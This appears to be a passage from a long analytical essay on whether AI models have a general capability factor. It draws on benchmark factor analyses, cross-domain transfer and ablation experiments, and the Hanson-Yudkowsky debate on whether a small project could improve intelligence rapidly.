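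Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found much more structure. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, which they treat as skills, such as understanding long documents, following instructions truthfully and graduate-level reasoning. Some tasks that look alike depended on different skills. For example, two sets of factual questions, GPQA and TriviaQA, loaded most heavily on different factors, while a summarising task and a mathematics test shared one. Two models with almost the same rating from human users had quite different skill profiles. The eight factors changed little when the researchers left out a random 30% of the models.

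This might seem to contradict the studies that found one dominant factor, but the two descriptions can fit the same data. Maimon and colleagues required their skills to be uncorrelated, as Hampshire's team did with brain networks, and then rotated the factors to make them easier to interpret. Suppose there are four benchmarks, two of mathematics and two of writing. We can describe them with a general factor and a second factor that contrasts mathematics with writing, or with two separate skills:

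| | General factor | Contrast | Skill 1 | Skill 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmarks | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Writing benchmarks | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

To get the correlation between two benchmarks, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add up the products. Both descriptions give 0.80 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.48 for benchmarks of different kinds, so the scores can't show which description is right. Researchers who prefer the first will report a general factor that accounts for 64% of the variance, while those who prefer the second will report two independent skills that account for 40% each.

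*AI Cartography* (2026) includes among its candidate models one that allows no correlation between benchmarks, which it describes as the modular view of AI, and another with a single general factor. Since benchmarks do correlate, the first model is bound to fit the data worse. Readers could easily mistake this for evidence against modules in Thomson's sense, but benchmarks that share independent modules also correlate.

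### What makes models different from people

People who take an IQ test in the same year are all products of roughly the same evolution, but companies design each new AI model to beat its predecessors. A benchmark study that includes models from 2020 and 2025 will therefore find that the newer ones are better at everything. Epoch warns that benchmarks whose results span many years show higher correlations for this reason.

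In Krakauer's data, a linear trend over time accounts for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond. If scores on the two had nothing in common except this trend, they would still correlate at $\sqrt{0.47 \times 0.72}$, or 0.58.

To remove the trend, Krakauer measured how far each model was above or below the score expected for its release date. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks were still positive, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So the difference between old and new models doesn't explain most of the general factor. Among models released at about the same time, those that were unusually good at mathematics also tended to be unusually good at programming.

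However, 77% isn't obviously the more accurate figure. Release date is a proxy for things that improve models, such as more computing power, more data and better methods, and some of these may be the common causes that researchers are looking for. Removing the trend over time removes their effects, along with correlations that arise only because separate improvements happened at the same time.

Krakauer also mentions that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their scores correlate even without a common mechanism. Models differ in how much of this text they have learned, and the effect depends on those differences. The same web pages contain mathematics, code and history, so a model that has learned more from them will tend to be better at all three.

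Developers also know which benchmarks their models will be judged on. They can train for them, and benchmark questions sometimes leak into the training text. If this happens more at one company than another, its models will score higher on many benchmarks at once, which will look like general capability in a factor analysis.

Finally, many open models are slightly altered copies of a few originals, so they are not independent of each other in the way that people in a sample are. This is why Ilić and Gignac discarded most of their sample. Kearns kept 4,395 models from the next version of the same leaderboard, but these provide far fewer than 4,395 separate pieces of evidence.

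### Separating ability from size

In a thesis, Kearns examined whether the general factor simply measures how big a model is. Kearns used 19 kinds of puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and evaluating logical formulas. Models' scores on these puzzles had an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after controlling for each model's number of parameters.

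Size therefore explains a substantial part of the correlations, but most of the average correlation remains. With an average correlation of 0.48 across 19 tests, the first component must account for at least half of the variance.

Kearns draws a stronger conclusion from a factor analysis, that the dominant factor is "illusory", a stand-in for the AI model's size. In an ordinary five-factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explained. Kearns then allowed for the S-shaped relation between ability and score, and let size influence every factor. In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

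The thesis's own results point to another explanation. Kearns also fitted a model with the S-shaped relation but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the dominant factor had disappeared before size was added. It broke up because of the change in how scores relate to ability, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom of the scale.

Kearns also tested how well each approach could predict the best models' scores on a puzzle from the results of weaker models. The average error was 1.16 with the new model and 1.47 with Ruan's method, a difference that was not statistically significant. Predictions from size alone were much worse, with an error of 3.56. If the abilities these methods estimate were only stand-ins for size, they should not predict scores so much better than size does.

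Parameter count is also only part of scale. Two models of the same size can have had very different amounts of training, and Kearns did not control for that. Some of the remaining correlation of 0.48 may come from differences in training data and compute.

If further work showed that the general factor was entirely due to scale, Kearns would count this against the factor, since size is a design choice and not an ability. But the result would also be important evidence that many abilities can improve together. Scale would be an input common to a model's modules, and because it differs enormously between AI models, those modules would not vary independently.

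### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose while companies were all building larger versions of the same kind of model and fell when they began to specialise. The evidence comes from dividing the models into periods and analysing four of the benchmarks (all but GPQA Diamond) in each.

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
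| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last number means little because it comes from only four models. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still explain half to two-thirds of the variance on average, since chance correlations are large in such a small group. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small for a proper test and calls the apparent second factor in this period suggestive. In the groups large enough to test, a second factor was never significant.

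The fall between the two middle periods has somewhat better support. With GPQA Diamond added, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes this to real divergence between models, but it could also happen if the later models were closer to each other in overall ability. For example, if a single property accounts for 90% of the variance on each of five benchmarks, the benchmarks correlate at 0.90 and the first component accounts for 92%. If the property has the same effects in a later group of models but half the standard deviation, the correlations drop to 0.69 and the first component to 75%. A smaller spread in ability is plausible here because average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and models near the top of a scale have less room to differ.

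Krakauer also reports that adding one model, DeepSeek V3, to the sample "rotated" the general factor, meaning that the benchmarks' weights changed. The rotation was 6.4 degrees, which leaves the old and new weights 99% similar by the usual measure (the cosine of the angle between them), so the change is small and gives weak support for a theory.

Krakauer also claims that models trade some abilities off against others. After subtracting the first component from the scores, Krakauer correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor.

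Most of this negative correlation comes from subtracting the first component. That component gives almost equal weight to all five benchmarks, so removing it leaves five remainders that add up to roughly zero for every model. If one is above zero, the others must be below it on average. For five remainders with equal variance, the variance of their sum is proportional to $5 + 20\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is their average correlation. The sum barely varies, so $\bar r$ must be close to −0.25. An average close to Krakauer's −0.24 would therefore appear even if no model gave up one ability for another.

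The differences between pairs of benchmarks are more informative. Once the first component was removed, scores in competition mathematics and graduate science correlated at 0.59, and scores in school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, while scores in school arithmetic and graduate science correlated at −0.80. This suggests that some models are relatively better at hard reasoning and others at routine execution. But the pattern concerns only the tenth of the variance that the first component does not explain.

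### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch describes two ways a single dimension could come to dominate benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Developers do all of it because their customers want models that can do many things.

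A simple calculation shows why the scores look alike in both. Let the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ be

$$s_{mb} = B_m + e_{mb},$$

where $e_{mb}$ varies independently across models and benchmarks. In the deep world, $B_m$ is the model's underlying ability, and $e_{mb}$ is whatever is peculiar to the benchmark. In the contingent world, $B_m$ is how much the developer spends on each ability on average, and $e_{mb}$ is how much more or less than average it spends on this one. Either way, any two benchmarks correlate at

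$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(B)}{\operatorname{Var}(B)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

If the standard deviation of $B$ is twice that of $e$, the correlation is 0.8, and the first component of ten benchmarks accounts for 82% of the variance. In the contingent world this happens because some developers spend more than others on everything, even though work on mathematics does not improve programming.

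Some AI systems have had narrow abilities and others broad ones. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch considers the Claudiness dimension a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch thinks developers' current spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy data for particular industries if a general ability carried over to them. But data bought for one industry might also help with other tasks.

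A better test would use unusual tasks that developers had no reason to train for. Scores on these tasks should still correlate with general capability in the deep world, but much less in the contingent world. Epoch suggests this test but sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which biases the set of benchmarks that people know about.

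The neuropsychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted are fairly close to what Epoch has in mind. Besides Raven's matrices, they include a search for tokens hidden in boxes and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. This is evidence for at least some general ability, although with ten models the true correlation could be as low as 0.5. The picture version of Raven's matrices barely correlated with the standard benchmarks (0.09), but that estimate is even less certain, and the true correlation could be moderate. The tests are also famous, so the models' training data certainly included descriptions of them, even if the particular puzzles were new.

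Progress would not necessarily be slow in the contingent world. Epoch expects that developers could keep raising scores on every benchmark as long as they had suitable training data and enough compute. But they would have to pay for each improvement separately, so broad progress would continue only while investors kept funding it. In the deep world, some of those improvements would follow from others at no extra cost.

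## Evidence from experiments on AI models

Epoch's deep and contingent worlds produce the same benchmark scores, but improving a model at one thing has different effects in each. Researchers can test this on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They can train a copy on one subject and retest it on others, or switch off a few of its components and see which scores fall.

Training usually adjusts every weight in a model, so even if training on mathematics raised every score, it wouldn't show that improving one part of the model would raise them all. Switching off a component does change just one part, but it only makes the model worse.

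### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems in two ways. Qwen3-14B-Base is an open model with 14 billion parameters, trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate solutions, which here came from a stronger model. The table gives scores in per cent.

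| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
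| Common sense | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics. The copy that learned by reinforcement also improved on all eight other tests, while the copy that learned by imitation got worse on six of them. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 models that other groups had trained.

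The jump in planning probably has little to do with mathematics. A third copy, trained to imitate solutions written without long reasoning, gained less than 5 points in mathematics on average, yet its planning score rose to 69.3%. Perhaps the original model often reached the right answer but didn't give it in a form that the marking program could read. Reinforcement learning still produced far transfer (improvement in a different subject), raising scores on the other three reasoning tests by 9.5 points on average, compared with 26 points for mathematics.

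Reinforcement learning also changed the model less than imitation training did. In the reinforcement-trained model's solution to one word problem, only 15 words ranked differently than they would have in the original model, compared with 390 for the copy trained by imitation. Across mathematics problems, the changes from reinforcement learning often involved connecting words such as "but" and "so". This suggests that the training mostly changed how the model works through a problem, rather than the knowledge it contains.

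### Why other studies find less transfer

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. One programming model gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 in other subjects, while a mathematics model gained 5 in mathematics and nearly 2 elsewhere.

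They also trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from one area. Training on mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on knowledge-heavy subjects did help with mathematics and programming.

Hu and colleagues may have reached a different conclusion from Huan's team because the two groups started with different models. Hu and colleagues mostly chose models that could already follow instructions, and the one they trained themselves had already learned step-by-step reasoning from a stronger model. Huan's team started from a model without this preparation. Almost any reinforcement learning might teach such a model to reason in steps and finish with a clear answer. These skills would help on many tests, but a model only needs to learn them once.

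Other experiments support this explanation. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model grading the replies, raised mathematics and programming scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, even though the models remained poor at the games. Neither kind of training probably taught the models much mathematics.

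Even near transfer, to new kinds of problem in the same subject, can be hard to measure. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to find mathematical counterexamples. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The training included no problems from that benchmark and no practice in its answer format. But in the study described next, a closely related model scored about 40% on the same benchmark before any such training. The starting score of 13% may therefore reflect how the model responded to the prompt as well as its mathematical ability.

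### Which subjects benefit from training on others

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, and tested each copy on all four. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles covered 36 other types. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

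| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

On average, training on the other subjects raised mathematics scores 82% as much as training on mathematics did. It raised logic scores only 11% as much as training on logic did, and puzzle scores only 12% as much as training on puzzles did. The science results are harder to interpret because scores started near 10% on a test where guessing would give 25%. The copies trained on mathematics and logic still finished below 25%, so their gains are not evidence that they got better at science.

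Yang and colleagues suspect that mathematics improves so easily because the model had already seen a lot of it while learning to predict text. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) gives a similar explanation. It used six subjects and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and found that training on other subjects readily improved performance in mathematics, programming and science.

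These results fit the contingent world better than the deep one. The model needed practice on logic problems to improve a great deal at logic. If reinforcement learning raised a single underlying ability, training on other subjects should have produced a large improvement too, since the model had plenty of room to improve. A general habit of careful reasoning does seem to carry over, but mostly to subjects the model already knows. The experiments don't show whether the original training on text, which is far longer and broader, builds separate abilities or one general ability. Most of them also used models much smaller than the leading ones.

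Training on one subject can also undo earlier progress in another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38% to 25%. When mathematics came first, the science score reached 41%. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often lowered programming scores. Training on several subjects at once can avoid such losses. One of Yang's models trained on mathematics, science and logic together and scored 80%, 40% and 95% respectively, compared with 83%, 38% and 88% for models trained on a single subject.

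### Switching off the parts that a task uses

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for counterparts of the brain's networks in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four groups: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In people, formal reasoning uses the multiple-demand regions, and each of the other groups has its own network.

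For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then scored every neuron, a single unit of the model, by

$$a_i = (z_i - z_i')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the neuron's activity on the two problems and $L$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the other one. A neuron scores high if its activity differs between the problems and the answer depends on that activity. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, replaced their activity with what it would be on the other problem of the pair, and measured how far accuracy fell on every other task.

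| Neurons disrupted | Fall in the same group (points) | Fall in other groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is good evidence that the models contain specialised parts. Similar wording in similar tasks can't fully explain the result, because GPT-2, an old model that can't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

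The models' counterpart of the multiple-demand regions was much narrower than the human one, since disrupting it hardly affected physical or social reasoning. But the method can't detect a part that works the same way on every problem. If a neuron is equally active on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, then $z_i - z_i'$ is zero and so is the neuron's score, however much the model depends on it.

Other groups have found similar specialisation, though some of the evidence is weaker. As described in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) used a technique from brain imaging to find language units and showed that removing them impaired language tasks, but their results for multiple-demand units were preliminary. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that AlKhamissi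 and colleagues may simply have removed outlier neurons that the whole model needs. In *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), which covered 20 models, removing units for reasoning about other minds lowered scores on social tasks and on understanding implied meaning, but mostly spared basic language tests. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports language, multiple-demand and social units in one model, based on how strongly the units respond rather than on the effects of removing them.

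Whether a model looks general or modular also depends on the size of the parts being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of parts that both use by the number that either uses. For whole components of Gemma-2 models, such as attention heads (which move information between words), one method gave overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00. For single neurons, overlap did not exceed 0.19 in any model, except between two very similar sets of science questions.

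### A few weights that everything depends on

Some individual weights matter to almost everything a model does. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few of these "super weights" to zero in five models. OLMo-1B has just over a billion weights, but zeroing these few multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 3,663. Its accuracy on a school science test fell from 61% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

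In five other models, the researchers chose weights by size alone, and removing them had no measurable effect. So either those models have no super weights or size is a poor way to find them.

Super weights are essential, like the brainstem, but training them alone is a poor way to improve a model. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science test fell to 26%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised it to 64%, and a method that made small coordinated changes across whole layers reached about 67%.

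Liu and colleagues (2025), cited in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026), found that amplifying certain groups of neurons improved performance, but only on some tasks. Amplifying a group of neurons is closer to improving one component than retraining a whole model is.

### When tasks share parts

In Thomson's model, improving a module helps every test that uses it, but components of language models don't always behave this way. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one task and tested them on another. They used 24 pairs of tasks drawn from translation, question answering and judging whether a review is positive. Performance on the second task usually fell, and it fell more when the two tasks shared more components. Freezing the shared components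 during training prevented part of the decline, which suggests changes to those components caused some of it.

The training had adapted the shared parts to one task and made them work less well for the other. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also notes that an attention head used by several tasks may produce different outputs for each. Enough such interference would remove the positive manifold, as in McFarland's simulations.

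Using the same parts for different tasks can help a model when the tasks are similar enough. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) studied small models that learned to handle longer problems in one task after practising longer problems in a related one. This ability transferred better when the two tasks relied on the same attention heads, but the researchers found no such link for a pair of unrelated tasks.

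### The test that nobody has run

The sampling model predicts that AI models' scores on two tasks will correlate more strongly if the tasks share more components. Soreq and colleagues made this comparison for human brains, but nobody seems to have published one for AI models. The nearest evidence comes from *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), the study by Burnell and colleagues described above. Correlations were generally strongest between tasks that people had judged to need the same ability, but the researchers did not count the components those tasks shared.

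Two tasks that use the same number of components and have an overlap of $J$, as defined above, share a fraction $s = 2J/(1+J)$ of their components. If the modules are independent, the tasks' scores should correlate at $s$. Han and colleagues found average overlaps of 12.9% within groups of tasks and 3.0% between groups, which implies correlations of roughly 0.23 and 0.06.

Benchmark scores correlate much more strongly than the overlap between tests implies. *RA-MoE* (2026), for example, found an overlap of only 0.054 between school arithmetic (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU) in a model made of many separate "experts". That implies a correlation of 0.10, but the average correlation was nearly 0.9 among the five tests in Krakauer's main analysis, which include both GSM8K and MMLU.

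Shared neurons or experts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the general factor on their own. Something must also improve separate parts together, as more training does. Suppose such a common input accounts for a share $q$ of the variance in each score. The correlation becomes

$$r = q + (1-q)s.$$

If $q$ were 0.7, Han's overlaps would imply correlations of 0.77 within groups and 0.72 between them, close to Epoch's medians of 0.79 and 0.68. Han and Epoch used different tasks and models, so this near match is only an illustration. Larger components would also give different values of $s$.

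A proper test would use the same tasks and models for both measurements. Researchers could train a few hundred small models, giving each one independently chosen amounts of mathematics, code, legal text and so on. They would find which components each task uses, at several scales, and plot the correlation between each pair of tasks' scores against $s$. The height of the fitted line at $s = 0$ would estimate $q$, which should be close to zero in the contingent world, because extra mathematics would not improve legal reasoning, but stay high in the deep world, because each kind of text would raise the same underlying ability. Han and colleagues found similar patterns of overlap across their six models, so researchers might not need to map every model.

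Two published results could help check whether shared components explain the correlations between tests. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) found that about 26% of attention heads helped with grammar, 27% with common sense and 53% with mathematics. If the overlaps were random, mathematics should have the highest loading on the general factor, and its scores should correlate with those for common sense at $\sqrt{0.53 \times 0.27}$, or 0.38, before adding any common input. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming benchmark and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so those two should share few components.

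Even a strong match would not show whether improving a shared part helps both tasks. To find out, researchers could use problems from one task to train only the components it shares with a second task, then test the model on the second task. For comparison, they would train the same number of components that only the first task uses. Li and colleagues' results suggest that performance on the second task could get worse, so the experiment would be worth repeating with problems from both tasks.

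## Whether software intelligence can be improved at one place

Hanson was arguing about software when he wrote that intelligence has "no one place to improve it". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that a single AI project might overtake humanity's combined ability in a short time, possibly days. Hanson couldn't see how a project with a tiny share of the world's resources would do this in weeks. A project that started with a thousandth of the world's capacity to innovate would have to double its own capacity about ten times to catch up, which means doubling every three days to finish within a month.

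### Hanson's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is ability at mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
2. Most tasks use many modules, and a system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good ones.
3. A general factor would therefore appear even if the modules varied independently.
4. So there is no one place to improve intelligence, and progress means improving a great many modules.
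5. A small project can't do that much work faster than everyone else combined, so it can't outrun the world.

Hanson accepted that better software might help people write better software. But he thought this would help a project's competitors almost as much as the project itself. If the project kept its improvements secret, it would have less to sell and less money to grow.

He drew partly on his nine years as an AI researcher, which had ended two decades earlier. During those years he never saw one reasonable architecture (the overall design of a system) do hugely better than another, and getting many details right mattered more. He also thought most software progress had to wait for cheaper hardware to make good ideas affordable. He made an exception for computer emulations of human brains, because copying a brain would move a lot of intelligence into machines without anyone having to create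 it.

Hanson's book about such emulations, *The Age of Em* (2016), repeats the case in fifteen brief points, which Muehlhauser quotes. Hanson writes that brains resemble cities and economies, where the overall plan matters less than a mass of capable detail. He adds that new proposals for AI architectures were becoming rarer, that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence isn't vastly more productive in research than in other work. If these claims are true, a small team is unlikely to have an insight worth more than everyone else's efforts. A reader commented on Muehlhauser's page that the works Hanson cites support such strong assertions much less well than his wording suggests.

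### Many modules, one way of making them

People who expected an intelligence explosion had cited the human IQ factor as evidence that intelligence could be improved at a single place. The sampling model allowed Hanson to reject this argument. But the model doesn't rule out a single cause, so he needed another argument to show that no such place exists.

Hanson also argued from the number of modules. He is right that improving modules one at a time achieves little when there are thousands of them, but an input they share could improve many together. The obvious candidates in software are compute, training data and the learning algorithm. In 2014 Hanson pictured programmers writing modules, adapting them to new uses and selling them to each other. In a neural network, a training process produces all the modules instead, so a better process could improve many at once.

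Hanson's answer was that a project could become much better at learning only by becoming much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. The history of language models mostly counts against this view. Developers trained networks with a single method, predicting the next word of ordinary text, and the same network learned grammar, history, arithmetic and programming. Later stages of training look more like what Hanson described. In the experiments on reinforcement learning, practice in one subject mostly helped with subjects the model already knew.

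### The debate with Yudkowsky

Hanson had been arguing about this since 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve those same tools and keeps the results secret until it can dominate most industries.

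The closest real example Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who planned in the 1960s to use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools never made the team radically more productive, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

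Yudkowsky emphasised what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Engelbart's team could give its engineers better tools but not better brains. In a 2023 interview, Hanson and Hanania's *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, Hanson argued that firms are already "superintelligences" and improve only slowly. The same reply applies, because firms consist of people whose brains they can't redesign.

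Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each neutron produces, on average, fewer than one new neutron, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the scientists stopped it. For AI, the corresponding number, $k$, is roughly how much further improvement each improvement produces.

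Even if Hanson is right that there is no single place to improve, that doesn't rule out an explosion. A system might have to improve hundreds of modules separately and still have a $k$ above 1, provided the improvements made it good enough at finding further improvements. It could also have one component that affected everything but was so hard to improve that $k$ stayed below 1.

Yudkowsky's evidence for a high $k$ came partly from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from earlier apelike ancestors to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently did not become drastically harder to improve. Yudkowsky himself calls this "incredibly oversimplified". The time evolution takes to make a change is also an uncertain guide to how hard the same change would be for an engineer.

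In *The Age of Em*, Hanson instead argues that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that humans pulled ahead mainly by sharing culture. A small difference could have had large effects once it let people pass on discoveries faster than they lost them.

This is a plausible alternative to a large improvement in the brain itself. But it means that a modest change can have enormous effects if it improves how a species learns. We can't tell from the human general factor whether such a change happened, because an advantage that all humans share doesn't show up in *g*.

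### The bitter lesson and its limits

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Scott Alexander defends the idea of general intelligence without claiming that it is one thing. He compares intelligence to strength. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, partly because age, health and hormones affect all muscles, so "strength" is a useful word even though the body has no separate organ for it. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands.

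The essay's title refers to a lesson the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew from the history of AI, that adding compute and training data works better than building in experts' understanding of a subject. Alexander argues that bigger networks with more data improve at many different tasks together, as they did between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If AI became better than people at designing chips, it could help make still larger networks. He claims only that this makes an intelligence explosion a coherent idea, not that one will happen.

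Some readers objected that humans share a brain design, while AI systems can have very different ones. If a task needs a part that a system doesn't have, improving an input that its other parts share won't make up for it. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 might do well on a bar exam, but it couldn't represent a client over several meetings because it had no long-term memory, and more training text would not have given it one.

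The objection limits Alexander's claim but doesn't refute it. Among models with similar designs, increasing size seems to improve many abilities together, although size explained only part of the correlations in Kearns's data.

But compute and data are expensive, and any company with enough money can buy more of them. So even if they are the main way to improve intelligence, a small project is unlikely to get ahead of the rest of the world by using them. Both Alexander's view of common inputs and Hanson's view of small projects could therefore be right.

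Hanson had written earlier that architecture mattered only modestly, but in a later post, *AI Architecture*, he thought it had plausibly contributed substantially to performance. His evidence was that developers repeatedly started over with new architectures when they could have built on old ones. He called language models impressive, but no more so than the best systems of earlier decades had seemed in their time. He thought more hardware and data alone would not give them a wide range of human-level abilities.

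The record since then isn't a clean test of that last claim, because developers also changed how they trained and used the models. For example, they taught models to reason at length before answering, which by one estimate is equivalent to a tenfold increase in the compute used for initial training.

### A few large improvements or many small ones

If Hanson was right that details matter more than architecture, the history of language models should consist mostly of small improvements. Researchers measure an improvement by how much compute it saves, so a method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute is a tenfold gain in efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from historical models that efficiency had increased about 20,000-fold in nine years.

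The best-known change was the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017 that lets a network relate all the words in a passage directly to each other. Ho and colleagues estimated that it made models about seven times as efficient. Because gains multiply, researchers usually compare their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounted for about 20% of the progress, or nearly two years' worth. This fits fairly well with Hanson's view that progress comes from many contributions.

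Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a very different result by experiment. They trained small transformers with and without later refinements, such as better optimisers, which control how training adjusts the weights. They also trained LSTMs, older networks that read text one word at a time, and compared how all these models improved with more compute.

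Most refinements saved less than half the compute, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes tested, including the switch from LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement from combining them was only 7.9-fold.

The transformer's advantage also grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to typical training runs of 2023 and added a few estimates from other studies to get the following breakdown.

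| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of progress (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

On this account, Hanson was badly wrong about architecture. He may still have reported his experience accurately, because a design whose advantage grows with compute would not have stood out on the computers of the 1980s and early 1990s. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers can easily miss such designs today for the same reason.

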